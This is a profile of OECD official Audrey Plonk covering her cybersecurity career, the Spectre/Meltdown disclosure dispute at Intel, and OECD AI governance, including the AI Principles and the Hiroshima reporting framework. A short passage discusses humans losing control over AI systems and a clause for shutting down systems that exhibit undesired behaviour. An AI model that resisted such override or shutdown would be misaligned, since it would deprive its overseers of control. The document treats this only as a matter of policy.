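# Audrey Plonk on digital policy and AI governance at the OECD

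## Plonk's post and how the OECD makes AI policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental body through which governments, mostly of wealthy democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards. Audrey Plonk is one of two deputy directors of its Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. She is responsible for the directorate's digital work, which the OECD's biography *Audrey Plonk* divides into AI and emerging technologies, data governance and data flows, security and safety online, and connectivity and infrastructure. She also represents the OECD in international initiatives on these subjects.

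Plonk works in the OECD Secretariat, the permanent staff who do research, draft documents and convene meetings but do not vote. Governments decide what becomes an OECD standard, so the influence of an official in her position depends on what happens before that decision.

### Career

Plonk is American, studied international affairs at George Washington University, and came to AI by way of cybersecurity.

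- 2003–2006: consultant to the National Cyber Security Division of the US Department of Homeland Security, mostly on international questions, and for a time a US delegate to the OECD.
- End of 2006 to early 2008: OECD Secretariat, working on malicious software and the protection of critical information infrastructure.
- 2008–2019: Intel, from September 2008, after some months as an independent consultant to a US technology trade association. Her last posts there were Senior Director of Global Security Policy and Senior Director for Public Policy.
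- 2019–2023: head of the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division.
- Since 2023: deputy director.

The earlier dates come from the Computer History Museum's *Audrey Plonk*, a biography from her first years at Intel. The OECD gives only the year 2007 for her first period on its staff. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, still listed her as deputy director on 17 July 2026 in its own *Audrey Plonk*, which names her as a member of a task force on digital finance. No change of post has become public since.

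As head of division, Plonk led the staff who served two OECD committees, one on digital economy policy and one on consumer policy. *Audrey Plonk*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes her as responsible for implementing the committees' programme of work and managing the division. The OECD's biography credits her with "leading two OECD committees and six working parties", which is less exact because OECD committees consist of government delegates, who elect their own chairs.

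### The people around the post

Plonk's superior is Jerry Sheehan, who joined the OECD as director in 2023 after about 30 years in US science and information policy, including two stints in the White House science office. The OECD still listed him as director in mid-2026. Plonk's portfolio includes the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who came from Denmark's mission to the United Nations, has run the division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. The OECD's *Karine Perset* lists Perset as the division's deputy head, in charge of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website of AI policies, data and tools that the OECD launched in 2020.

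That arrangement is fairly new. The OECD's *Karine PERSET* shows that in December 2022 Perset ran an AI unit inside the Digital Economy Policy Division, which Plonk then headed. AI now has its own division, and Plonk's promotion put a head of division between her and the people who write the papers.

Yoichi Iida is outside this hierarchy. He is an official of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and in November 2019 he became chair of the committee that steers the OECD's digital and AI work, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida*, a conference biography from May 2025. The committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, became the Digital Policy Committee in 2024. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, the record of an Internet Governance Forum session, also lists Iida as chair. Neither source covers 2026, so someone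 else may now be chair.

Iida worked at the Secretariat on secondment from 1991 to 1993. He also chaired the G20 talks in 2019 and the G7 talks in 2023 that produced those groups' texts on AI. A committee chair like him can bring OECD material into other negotiations with a government's authority, which a deputy director cannot do.

### From draft to adopted text

For an AI standard, the Secretariat now prepares drafts and analysis, outside experts advise, a working party of national officials reviews the work, the Digital Policy Committee approves a proposal, and the OECD Council adopts it. The Council is the organisation's highest decision-making body and consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. It meets at ministerial level once a year.

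The OECD's best-known AI text, which contains the OECD AI Principles, was developed through a slightly shorter process. It is an OECD Recommendation, a Council text that is not legally binding but that adhering governments are expected to follow. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to work out what such principles might cover. The group included more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of participants shows that Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister who then chaired the committee, also chaired the expert group.

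The committee developed a draft Recommendation from the experts' final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May, a year after the process began. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported.

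Plonk's biographies give the year she returned to the OECD, 2019, but not the month. The experts had finished work on the original Principles by February of that year and the committee by mid-March, so there is little reason to credit her with them. There is more reason to credit her with the two revisions, which were both made while she was there.

In early 2022 the committee added a layer to the process by promoting an informal expert group on national AI policies to an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. OECD documents abbreviate it to AIGO, the same initials as the expert group of 2018. Governments nominate its members, who are mostly the national officials in charge of AI policy, and it gives direction to the committee's AI programme, according to the OECD. Juraj Čorba of Slovakia's informatisation ministry chaired it in 2024, according to the OECD's *Juraj Čorba*.

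The first revision was narrow. The committee approved a new definition of an "AI system" at a joint meeting with the working party on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The second revision arose because the Council's original text required the committee to report after five years on how governments were applying the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant. The committee produced that report through the working party and attached proposed amendments, which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024.

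The committee, which had proposed the Recommendation, concluded in the report that governments were implementing it and that it remained fully relevant. The OECD (2024) included adhering governments' own views on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI in the report, so it is useful evidence of what governments thought but weaker evidence of whether the Principles had changed anything.

### What the texts oblige governments to do

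Governments have developed more than 500 legal instruments at the OECD since 1961, and the OECD classifies them by legal force. The strongest of the Council's own acts is a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. A government that ignores the AI Recommendation therefore faces no penalty. Pressure to comply comes from other governments, through the committee's periodic reports and the Secretariat's published comparisons of national policy.

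A Declaration differs from a Recommendation mainly in that individual governments adopt it, usually at a meeting of ministers, rather than the Council on behalf of the organisation. It commits only the governments listed and tends to state general principles or long-term goals. One example is the 2022 declaration on government access to personal data held by companies, which the OECD counts among Plonk's achievements.

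No official in the OECD Secretariat can approve or block either instrument. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council acts by mutual agreement of its members, so a single government can stop a Recommendation by voting against it.

### Where a deputy director can shape the result

The Secretariat does control much of the work that precedes a vote. The fullest description of this work is in the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) issued for its network of AI experts. The experts are unpaid volunteers whose groups meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. These groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance in the organisation's name. Each member country may nominate up to two experts per group, and business, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community also have places.

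The Secretariat runs these groups. It nominates the co-chairs and selects them in consultation with member countries. It can add experts, with the co-chairs' approval, if a group lacks some expertise or is unbalanced. According to the document, the co-chairs' task includes "helping the Secretariat to set the strategic policy direction" of a group, which puts the staff in the lead. Staff also record the meetings and write the summaries.

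Secretariat staff also have some discretion when a group disagrees. A group aims for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a text, but it may settle for a majority of at least half the participants plus one. If it can't reach that majority either, the staff may still use the discussion in a report and choose how to describe the disagreement, provided they do so neutrally.

Evidence is probably the more important channel, because the Secretariat does most of the research behind the options that governments debate at the OECD. In an interview for *Inside the OECD*, a collection on the organisation's committee chairs, Iida said the OECD was the main "knowledge partner" in the G7 and G20 talks on digital policy and supported most of the analysis. He said he had received "tremendous support and guidance" from its staff when he chaired such talks. He was describing work he had overseen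 himself, and "guidance" is a strong word for an official to use about staff who formally serve governments, though a chair interviewed for a book about the OECD has reason to be generous.

Governments have more say over the agenda. The working party directs the AI programme, and the committee has to clear what the staff write. One paper (OECD, 2025) carries the usual notice that the Secretariat prepared it for publication and that the Digital Policy Committee and the committee on industry and innovation "approved and declassified" it (cleared it for public release) on 20 November 2025.

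These powers all belong to the Secretariat as a body, and Plonk's role in them is mostly managerial. She oversees the people who pick experts and write drafts, and she speaks for the organisation elsewhere. The published rules do not show how often she intervenes in individual drafts.

### The 2022 ministerial meeting and the Global Forum on Technology

Two of the achievements that the OECD credits to Plonk's years as head of division involved bringing people together. One was a ministerial meeting of the digital committee in Gran Canaria, Spain, on 14 and 15 December 2022. Nadia Calviño, then Spain's first vice-president and economy minister, chaired it, with Denmark, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States as vice-chairs. The OECD's members and the European Union took part, as did eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and, by video link, Ukraine. The OECD's *Chair's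 summary* (2022) also lists UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the ITU as observers, and representatives of business, labour, civil society and the technical community.

Plonk is credited with "delivering" the Gran Canaria meeting in one version of her biography and with "organising" it in another, which the OECD published. "Organising" is easier to defend, because the Secretariat's job was to get the ministers there with texts ready to adopt. The ministers were responsible for what they agreed, and Calviño issued the summary under her own responsibility as chair.

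The other is the launch of the Global Forum on Technology, a standing venue where governments, companies and other groups discuss particular technologies. The forum has no power to adopt standards. The OECD presents it as a response to gaps in existing forums. According to the OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud*, Thomas-Raynaud was given the task of setting it up in 2023 and leads it as head of a unit on emerging digital technologies, including quantum technologies. Perset's biography also says she oversees a forum of nearly the same name. Three officials thus have a role in the forum's history. Plonk headed the division when it launched, Thomas-Raynaud runs it, and Perset is the manager between them.

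### Three kinds of evidence about Plonk

The same problem of attribution affects everything the OECD has published on AI since 2019. Plonk's own words, in talks, interviews and articles under her name alone, are the best guide to what she thinks. But she is a serving official whose employer answers to governments. She is unlikely to criticise a member country or a text that the Council has adopted, so her silence on a point is weak evidence that she has no view on it.

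The posts Plonk wrote with colleagues, many of them for the OECD's AI blog, show positions she was willing to sign, but not who wrote each part or who compromised. The OECD attaches a disclaimer to such posts saying that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the organisation or its member countries. A co-written post is therefore closer to personal opinion than a committee paper is, though it presents the shared opinion of several people.

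Plonk managed the staff, so she can fairly take credit or blame for whether the reports, Recommendations and declarations from her time in office were competent, timely and useful to governments. Their content is harder to attribute to her, because experts comment on each text, national officials amend it and a committee clears it before it appears. Plonk may have argued for a stronger version and lost, or publicly defended a compromise she privately disliked. The revised AI Principles of 2024 show what governments could agree on that May, and she would have had to support them whatever she thought of them.

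## Cybersecurity policy at the OECD and Intel before 2019

*Malicious Software (Malware): A Security Threat to the Internet Economy* came out of Plonk's first period at the OECD. Malware includes programs such as viruses that damage a computer or give someone else control of it. The OECD Secretariat developed the report with a telecommunications working group of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, described it as a background report for ministers meeting in Seoul in June 2008.

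Plonk drafted the report with Anne Carblanc, a Secretariat colleague, and a group of experts. The Computer History Museum's biography calls Plonk the "primary author", and the later book version, *Computer viruses and other malicious software* (2009), lists her before Carblanc. The report is therefore easier to attribute to her than the AI texts she later oversaw.

### The argument of the malware report

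According to the report, malware spread partly because those best placed to stop an infection often do not bear its cost, so they do less about it than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Governments also lacked consistent data, which made it hard to judge how big the problem was or whether any measure worked. Countries and industries were each acting separately, which the report, as quoted by IT World Canada, called "a fragmented local response to a global threat".

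Much of the economics came from *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), a working paper for which the two academics and their colleagues interviewed 57 professionals in 2007. Van Eeten and Bauer thank Plonk and Carblanc for questions and comments, so the analysis is theirs and Plonk's contribution was to help turn it into policy. They call a cost that a decision imposes on other people an "externality".

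Criminals can add a home computer to a botnet, a network of infected machines under remote control, and use it to send spam, and the owner may not notice. The internet provider could phone the customer, but one medium-sized provider put the cost of an outgoing call at EUR 16 and an incoming call at EUR 8. Phoning 10,000 customers with infected computers once would cost EUR 160,000, before any of them called back for help. Most of the benefit would go to other people, such as those who receive the spam or run the websites that the botnet attacks, so a provider that considers only its own finances has a reason not to act.

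Other networks can push some of that cost back onto a provider by blacklisting, or refusing mail from addresses known to send spam. In one case, spammers opened more than a thousand accounts with a provider, and other networks blacklisted its mail servers. The provider received 30,000 calls from customers whose email no longer arrived, which cost about EUR 240,000 at EUR 8 a call. It then spent millions on monitoring equipment. It also closed a channel that infected machines use to send mail, which cost nothing but had taken its security staff years to get approved.

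This pressure is much weaker when only a few machines are infected. A security expert told van Eeten and Bauer that blacklisting a single customer's address has "exactly zero impact" on the provider. One provider also found that only a small percentage of the infected machines on its network showed up in complaints from outside. This weakens providers' incentives to act, and it means that anyone counting complaints would badly underestimate the number of infections.

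Banks were in a different position because many refunded customers who lost money to online fraud. They could also reduce this cost by changing their own systems. They still tolerated some fraud because stricter checks might have discouraged people from banking online.

The interviews are good evidence of how these incentives work, but only weak evidence of how much malware cost. The providers estimated the call costs themselves, although other providers confirmed that theirs were similar. The providers that agreed to talk were probably also more responsible than average, and van Eeten and Bauer describe rogue providers whose business model could include ignoring complaints.

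### What became of the proposed partnership

The report's main proposal was an international "Anti-Malware Partnership" between governments, companies and technical experts. It also called on all OECD members to ratify the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty meant to align national cybercrime laws. Boran (2008) reported in *How the internet economy is under threat* that 25 of 30 countries had signed the treaty but only eight had ratified it. The report also called for internet providers and domain name registrars to agree on common codes of practice.

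The partnership addressed fragmentation better than it addressed the economic problem. A forum can help a provider in one country find the right person in another, but it doesn't make either of them bear the cost of an infected customer. Van Eeten and Bauer's study was not meant to produce policy recommendations, but they suggested in general terms that governments should strengthen the existing pressures that return costs to those who cause them. The codes of practice came closer to doing this than the partnership did.

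The partnership seems never to have started. In July 2008 Keith Besgrove, an Australian official who chaired the OECD's working party on information security, told a UN telecoms forum that the OECD and APEC were "exploring options" for an anti-malware framework, according to his slides, *Regional and International Cooperation on Cybersecurity* (2008). Two years later, Route Fifty's *Has Conficker spurred a new model for security response?* (2010) quoted a director at the security company Symantec as saying that there were still no internationally established procedures for responding to malware. The article was about an ad hoc partnership formed to fight Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine).

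In October 2012, an industry group and an international anti-spam network came closer to the original idea by publishing joint guidance for companies and governments. A Canadian official led the work. A delegation presented the guidance to the OECD's consumer committee, and Besgrove's old working party reviewed it, according to *New Online and Mobile Best Practices Clarify Business and Governmental Security Tactics* (2012), a press release from the anti-spam organisation CAUCE. The release does not link the project to the 2008 proposal.

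Codes for internet providers did better. In March 2012 CSRIC, an advisory council to the US telecoms regulator, issued a voluntary one, the *U.S. Anti-Bot Code of Conduct (ABCs) for Internet Service Providers (ISPs)* (2012). That year the OECD's *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets* reviewed schemes in several countries under which providers warn customers with infected machines. There was already some evidence that such efforts were worthwhile. A follow-up study for the OECD by van Eeten, Bauer and two colleagues had found tenfold differences between providers in the number of infected machines, and lower infection rates where governments had acted, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010).

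None of this shows that the 2008 report caused the codes, which governments and industry may well have written anyway. But the report, which carries Plonk's name, supported a voluntary approach long before she defended voluntary reporting by AI developers.

During this period, Plonk also co-wrote comparisons of how governments protected critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on. Besgrove said the analysis drew on the practices of nine countries and became the basis for an OECD Recommendation that went to the Seoul meeting.

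### Policy work at Intel

Plonk moved from advising governments to representing Intel, a company they might regulate. According to the Computer History Museum's biography, she led Intel's global policy work on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and encryption and also worked on internet governance. The biography is the only evidence for her work on critical infrastructure and internet governance. It does not mention China, and no public statements by her about China from these years have been found.

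In *Furthering Intel's Security First Pledge with Cybersecurity Public Policy*, an April 2018 post on the company's website, Plonk wrote that the industry faced "renewed appeals from governments for access to encrypted communications". In response, she quoted a 2002 speech in which Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel executive, said that Intel "strongly opposes secret 'back doors'" in encrypted products, which are hidden ways for someone other than the sender and recipient to read a message. Plonk endorsed the company's position but did not argue for it, so the post gives little indication of how much police access, if any, she would have accepted.

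### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-documented episode of Plonk's years at Intel concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected almost all modern computer chips. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast internal memory. A malicious program can detect these traces by timing how long it takes to fetch different pieces of data, and use them to work out information it has no permission to read, such as a password. Meltdown lets a program read memory reserved for the operating system, while Spectre causes other programs to leak their own data. Both attacks require the attacker to get code running on the machine first.

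Companies usually handle such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix is ready. This avoids showing attackers how to exploit the flaw, but it also leaves users unaware that they are at risk. The longer the secrecy lasts, the greater the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently or that someone leaks it.

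Hardware makes this harder. A chip maker can't replace every processor already in use, so it has to work around the flaw by changing the chip's built-in code and operating systems. It depends on computer makers and cloud companies to test and deliver those changes, so more people have to know about the flaw while it is still secret.

Intel (2018) gives the main dates in a letter of 31 January to four committee and subcommittee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) adds the detail about ARM, a chip designer.

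- June 2017: Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, privately tells Intel and other companies. It normally allows 90 days before it publishes. ARM tells some of its customers within ten days.
- Second half of 2017: a small group of companies develops fixes. Project Zero consults them and extends its deadline to 9 January 2018. Intel tells selected computer makers and cloud providers, on condition that they keep the secret until then.
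- 3 January 2018: the news leaks and Google publishes. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, finds out from the public disclosure, as does the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate such cases. Intel speaks to US-CERT that day and again on 5 January.

The companies thus kept the flaws secret for more than six months, at least twice the usual period.

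### The dispute over whom Intel told

The US Congress objected most to the order in which people learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. Intel told the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo early but not the Department of Homeland Security, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that Huawei had also known before the public did, though CyberScoop did not report who had told it. Senators worried that a foreign government could have learned of the flaws through such companies and used them against American systems before the US government knew. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to look at ways to make federal suppliers notify the department promptly.

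Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January and that no company had asked the CERT Coordination Center for help, according to MeriTalk. But he singled out Intel, which had declined his invitation to testify, as the largest chip maker affected. An Intel spokesman told CyberScoop that the company had been answering the committee's questions since January and would continue.

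Some companies also had too little warning. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter to the CERT Coordination Center from Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They wrote that failing to give "timely notice" to companies that must test patches extensively could significantly increase the risks. One round of patches had made computers restart, and another had introduced a new flaw.

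Intel replied to the House that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more people would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. Intel said it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. It also said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first.

The argument about leaks is reasonable, and the early leak gives it some support. The point about the planned briefing is weaker, because Intel had known since June and still had not briefed the US government six days before the planned announcement. The leak therefore shortened the government's notice by a few days at most. It does not explain why Intel kept governments out for the preceding months, though Intel could defend that decision.

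### Plonk's post and the hardware disclosure project

Plonk's post appeared between Intel's letter and the Senate hearing. She wrote that she had been "intimately involved from day one" in Intel's response to the two flaws. If "day one" means June 2017, she knew about the flaws throughout the months they were kept secret, but she did not say so or describe what she did. Whether to tell governments was an obvious question for a senior public policy director, but nothing public shows what she advised.

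Plonk defended her employer in the post, writing that the response rested on "decades of leadership" in hardware security and privacy policy. She did not mention the complaints about Chinese customers or late notice. Her account of the history is also a little imprecise. She recalled that hackers in 2007 were "primarily hobbyists", but the malware report she was drafting around that time called malware "a multi-million dollar criminal industry".

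The post announced that Intel had asked the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group in Washington, to study how companies should disclose hardware flaws. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, would lead the project. The center's announcement of 12 April 2018 does not name Intel. The web version of the center's resulting paper, *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure*, does not say that Intel had asked for the work.

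The paper, which uses data up to February 2019, concluded that the existing process "works well". It made six recommendations, including that companies involve only those needed to develop, test and deliver a fix, enforce secrecy agreements more effectively, release fixes faster and get more users to install them. It also recommended that companies explain the process to policymakers, who might otherwise pass laws that leave users less safe.

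The Center sided with Intel's practice on the question that had angered the senators. It wrote that governments "should not routinely receive predisclosure vulnerability information" unless they are helping with the fix, because a government might use an unpatched flaw to attack an adversary, and telling one government creates pressure to tell others. That is a serious argument for a company that sells to both the United States and China, whoever commissioned the paper. But federal agencies can't prepare to protect their computers from a flaw they haven't heard of, which was Hassan's concern. Brief notice shortly before publication, which Intel said it had intended to give, might address both concerns. The Center advised companies to plan how they would deal with governments, "if at all", and left the decision to them.

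## The case for non-binding AI principles and voluntary reporting

Plonk worked at Intel, which decided for itself what to disclose about its flaws and when. At the OECD, she has argued for a similar freedom in AI policy, with governments agreeing on non-binding principles and companies choosing whether to report how they manage risk. Her main reason is that officials need better information about AI before they can govern it well.

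### What the Principles ask for

In OECD usage, trustworthy AI is AI that meets five values. The OECD addresses them to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI systems:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: organisations should keep humans able to oversee AI and should guard against misuse.
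- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge an output that harms them.
- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse.
- Accountability: those who build or use a system should answer for it, keep records that let others trace its decisions, and manage its risks throughout its life.

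Under five further recommendations, governments should fund research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate with each other. Much of the text includes the qualifier "as appropriate".

Plonk inherited the original version of 2019. VentureBeat still called her the "new head" of the division when it interviewed her in early 2020.

The narrow 2023 revision changed the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covers software that generates content, pursues goals nobody has spelled out, or keeps changing after release. The 2024 revision added that organisations should address misinformation that AI amplifies, help protect the integrity of information, and be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm, according to *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz's (2024) analysis for the tracking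 service Digital Policy Alert. The revision also added intellectual property to the listed risks, mentioned environmental sustainability explicitly, and asked governments to make their rules interoperable.

One change in 2024 may have weakened the text. Under the 2019 Principles, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it using "plain and easy-to-understand information". The 2024 version calls for plain information to help everyone affected by a system understand its output, but only "where feasible and useful". It separately calls for information that lets people challenge the output, but does not require this information to be plain. Giardini and Fritz describe the change the other way round.

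### Why the OECD built the Observatory

Plonk told VentureBeat that the OECD could have taken its new Principles and "put them on the shelf". Instead, it built the OECD.AI Policy Observatory so that people outside the organisation could use its data. When the website launched in February 2020, it had four parts. The first explained the Principles and gave examples of how to apply them, and the second collected OECD work on areas such as jobs, skills and trade. The third covered trends, combining the OECD's own databases with LinkedIn data on skills and Microsoft data on research. The fourth let users look up what each country was doing.

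Her example of a user was a small country that was writing its first AI strategy and could see what similar countries had done. She also said that policymakers did not understand the technology very well and that "it's easy to get scared when there's a lack of information". Her 2008 malware report included a related complaint that governments lacked consistent data.

By January 2024 the Observatory listed 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the implementation report the OECD (2024) presented to ministers that May. National officials supply the entries, which the OECD requests twice a year, so the database is a much better record of what governments have announced than of what worked. The report notes that few countries had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their AI strategies.

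The Observatory later added the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds cases of harm from AI in the world's press. The OECD started with press reports because many other incidents never become public. The monitor's counts therefore depend on what journalists notice as well as on how much harm occurs, and they leave out incidents that companies keep secret.

### The May 2024 post on adaptable rules

Plonk set out the case for the revised Principles in *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post she wrote with Juraj Čorba, Yoichi Iida and Karine Perset. The post is dated 20 May 2024, 17 days after ministers adopted the revision. All four had a stake in the revision, because Čorba and Iida chaired the official bodies that prepared it and Plonk and Perset managed the staff.

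They note that countries differ in culture and economy. Because the Principles are not binding, each government can adapt them to its circumstances "at a manageable pace". The four still expect governments to put the Principles into effect through existing or new legislation, and they write that national regulation will be crucial.

The implementation report gives this some support. The European Union was finishing a binding law that covers all sectors, while the United Kingdom and Israel preferred non-binding principles that each sector's regulator would apply. All three drew on OECD work. Only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 of the governments that had signed up to the Principles had one.

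But the difficulty governments mentioned most was turning such general values into practical measures. Several said that the Principles might not be enough to address AI's risks and that regulation was needed too. The evidence is limited on both sides, since only seven governments answered the question about the main risks of advanced AI.

The argument also has a gap, because differences between countries are a reason to make an international text general, and a treaty can be general too. The better reason to avoid a treaty is speed, which the post hardly mentions. The Council adopted the new definition of an AI system 23 days after the committee approved it, whereas in 2008 most OECD members had still not ratified the cybercrime treaty that Plonk's malware report recommended to them.

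### Shared definitions

Čorba, Iida, Plonk and Perset are more convincing when they argue that common definitions help make national laws compatible. If two countries mean the same thing by "AI system", their regulations can be "different but not conflicting", which is what the OECD means by interoperability. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023. This is probably the clearest effect the OECD's AI work has had on binding law.

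But a definition determines only which products a law covers, not what their makers must do. For example, the EU AI Act treats certain recruitment systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Under the British approach of 2023, regulators interpret non-binding principles for their own sectors. Officials in both places would agree that the software is AI. A company can probably satisfy both by meeting the stricter rules, so the two don't conflict, but the shared definition saves it little of that work.

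Another reason for caution is that national laws can all "align" with principles as broad as the OECD's and still differ a great deal. Giardini and Fritz compared national rules by sorting 74 kinds of regulatory requirement under the five values. After the OECD moved risk management from the safety value to accountability in 2024, they re-sorted their list to match. The share of requirements under accountability rose to 32%, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, although no country had changed a rule.

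### Tangible and hypothetical risks

The post is most debatable on which risks the Principles should cover. The four write that the Principles address tangible risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse and breaches of privacy, and that the OECD deals with "hypothetical scenarios" in other ways, such as foresight work. They think this keeps the Principles practical. For the same reason, they defend the OECD's preference for terms such as "fairness" over "ethics", which they consider subjective because values vary between cultures. This argument is weak because ideas of fairness vary too.

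The revised Principles don't fit this description very well. They call for mechanisms to ensure that systems which risk undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour" can be overridden, repaired or safely decommissioned. The implementation report proposed this clause in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, the standard example of a risk that sceptics called hypothetical. Loss of control was a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023.

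The post does not list the scenarios it refers to, so this is not a flat contradiction. The clause is also useful for ordinary faults. A bank needs to be able to switch off a lending system that discriminates, whatever anyone thinks about more capable AI. The clause covers a system's behaviour whatever the cause, so governments that disagreed about loss of control could all accept it. But that is a reason to write principles that work for both kinds of risk, and it makes the distinction between tangible and hypothetical risks much less important than the post suggests.

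The scenarios that count as tangible also change over time, and the formal review of the Principles is slow. The Council requires the next report within five years of the 2024 revision and then at least one every ten years. The committee can propose changes sooner, as it did in 2023, but somebody has to decide that a scenario has become tangible. Governments were already worried when the post appeared. In the OECD's questionnaire, they named aligning AI systems' objectives with human values among the most important policy priorities for advanced AI.

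### "Governance is more than regulation"

In December 2024 Plonk spoke by video link at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held that year in Riyadh, in a session that Iida chaired. In her closing remarks she said that "governance is more than regulation", and added that regulation was really important. She gave the example of another tool, a reporting framework for AI companies that the OECD hoped to finish that week. The IGF published only rough captions, so her exact words are uncertain.

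Plonk said that even people who work on AI every day "operate often in a vacuum", and that it is hard to regulate well in a vacuum. In her view, reports would turn voluntary commitments from "nice words on paper" into information that could guide policy, and a common format would let people compare companies "in an apples-to-apples way". She had also given trust as a reason earlier in the session, saying that at best about 8% of firms had adopted AI and that she thought more would do so only if people could trust it.

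### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and asked the OECD for help. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

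The first version of the reporting framework was open to any organisation that developed or deployed advanced AI and was based in an OECD country, another country that had adhered to the Principles, or a member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments now merged with the OECD's AI work. Participants answered 39 questions in seven sections, covering how they identify risks, manage risks and security, publish information about their systems, organise their own governance, label AI-generated content, invest in safety research, and try to benefit society more widely. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two Washington research organisations, describes this version in detail.

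According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The Secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but does not assess whether the answers are true. It publishes the report in full under the organisation's name.

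The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. Since the Secretariat doesn't verify reports, someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to discover the problem. Organisations are supposed to report every 12 months. By 19 November 2026, nine of the 25 that reported in 2025 had not filed again, including Amazon and SoftBank, and the OECD still showed their old reports.

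The OECD's list contained 60 reports on that date, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none in 2025 to ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and promoted the framework.

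### What companies reported

Perset also co-wrote, with Fialho Esposito, the OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks* (2025). Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar technical markers were mostly still at the pilot stage in larger firms. Several said filling in the questionnaire had helped their technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. These findings come from the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which also records that participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they feared it would penalise honest reporting.

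Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and were less impressed, though they consider the framework an important advance. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, not how. Companies often did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results that would show whether the tests worked.

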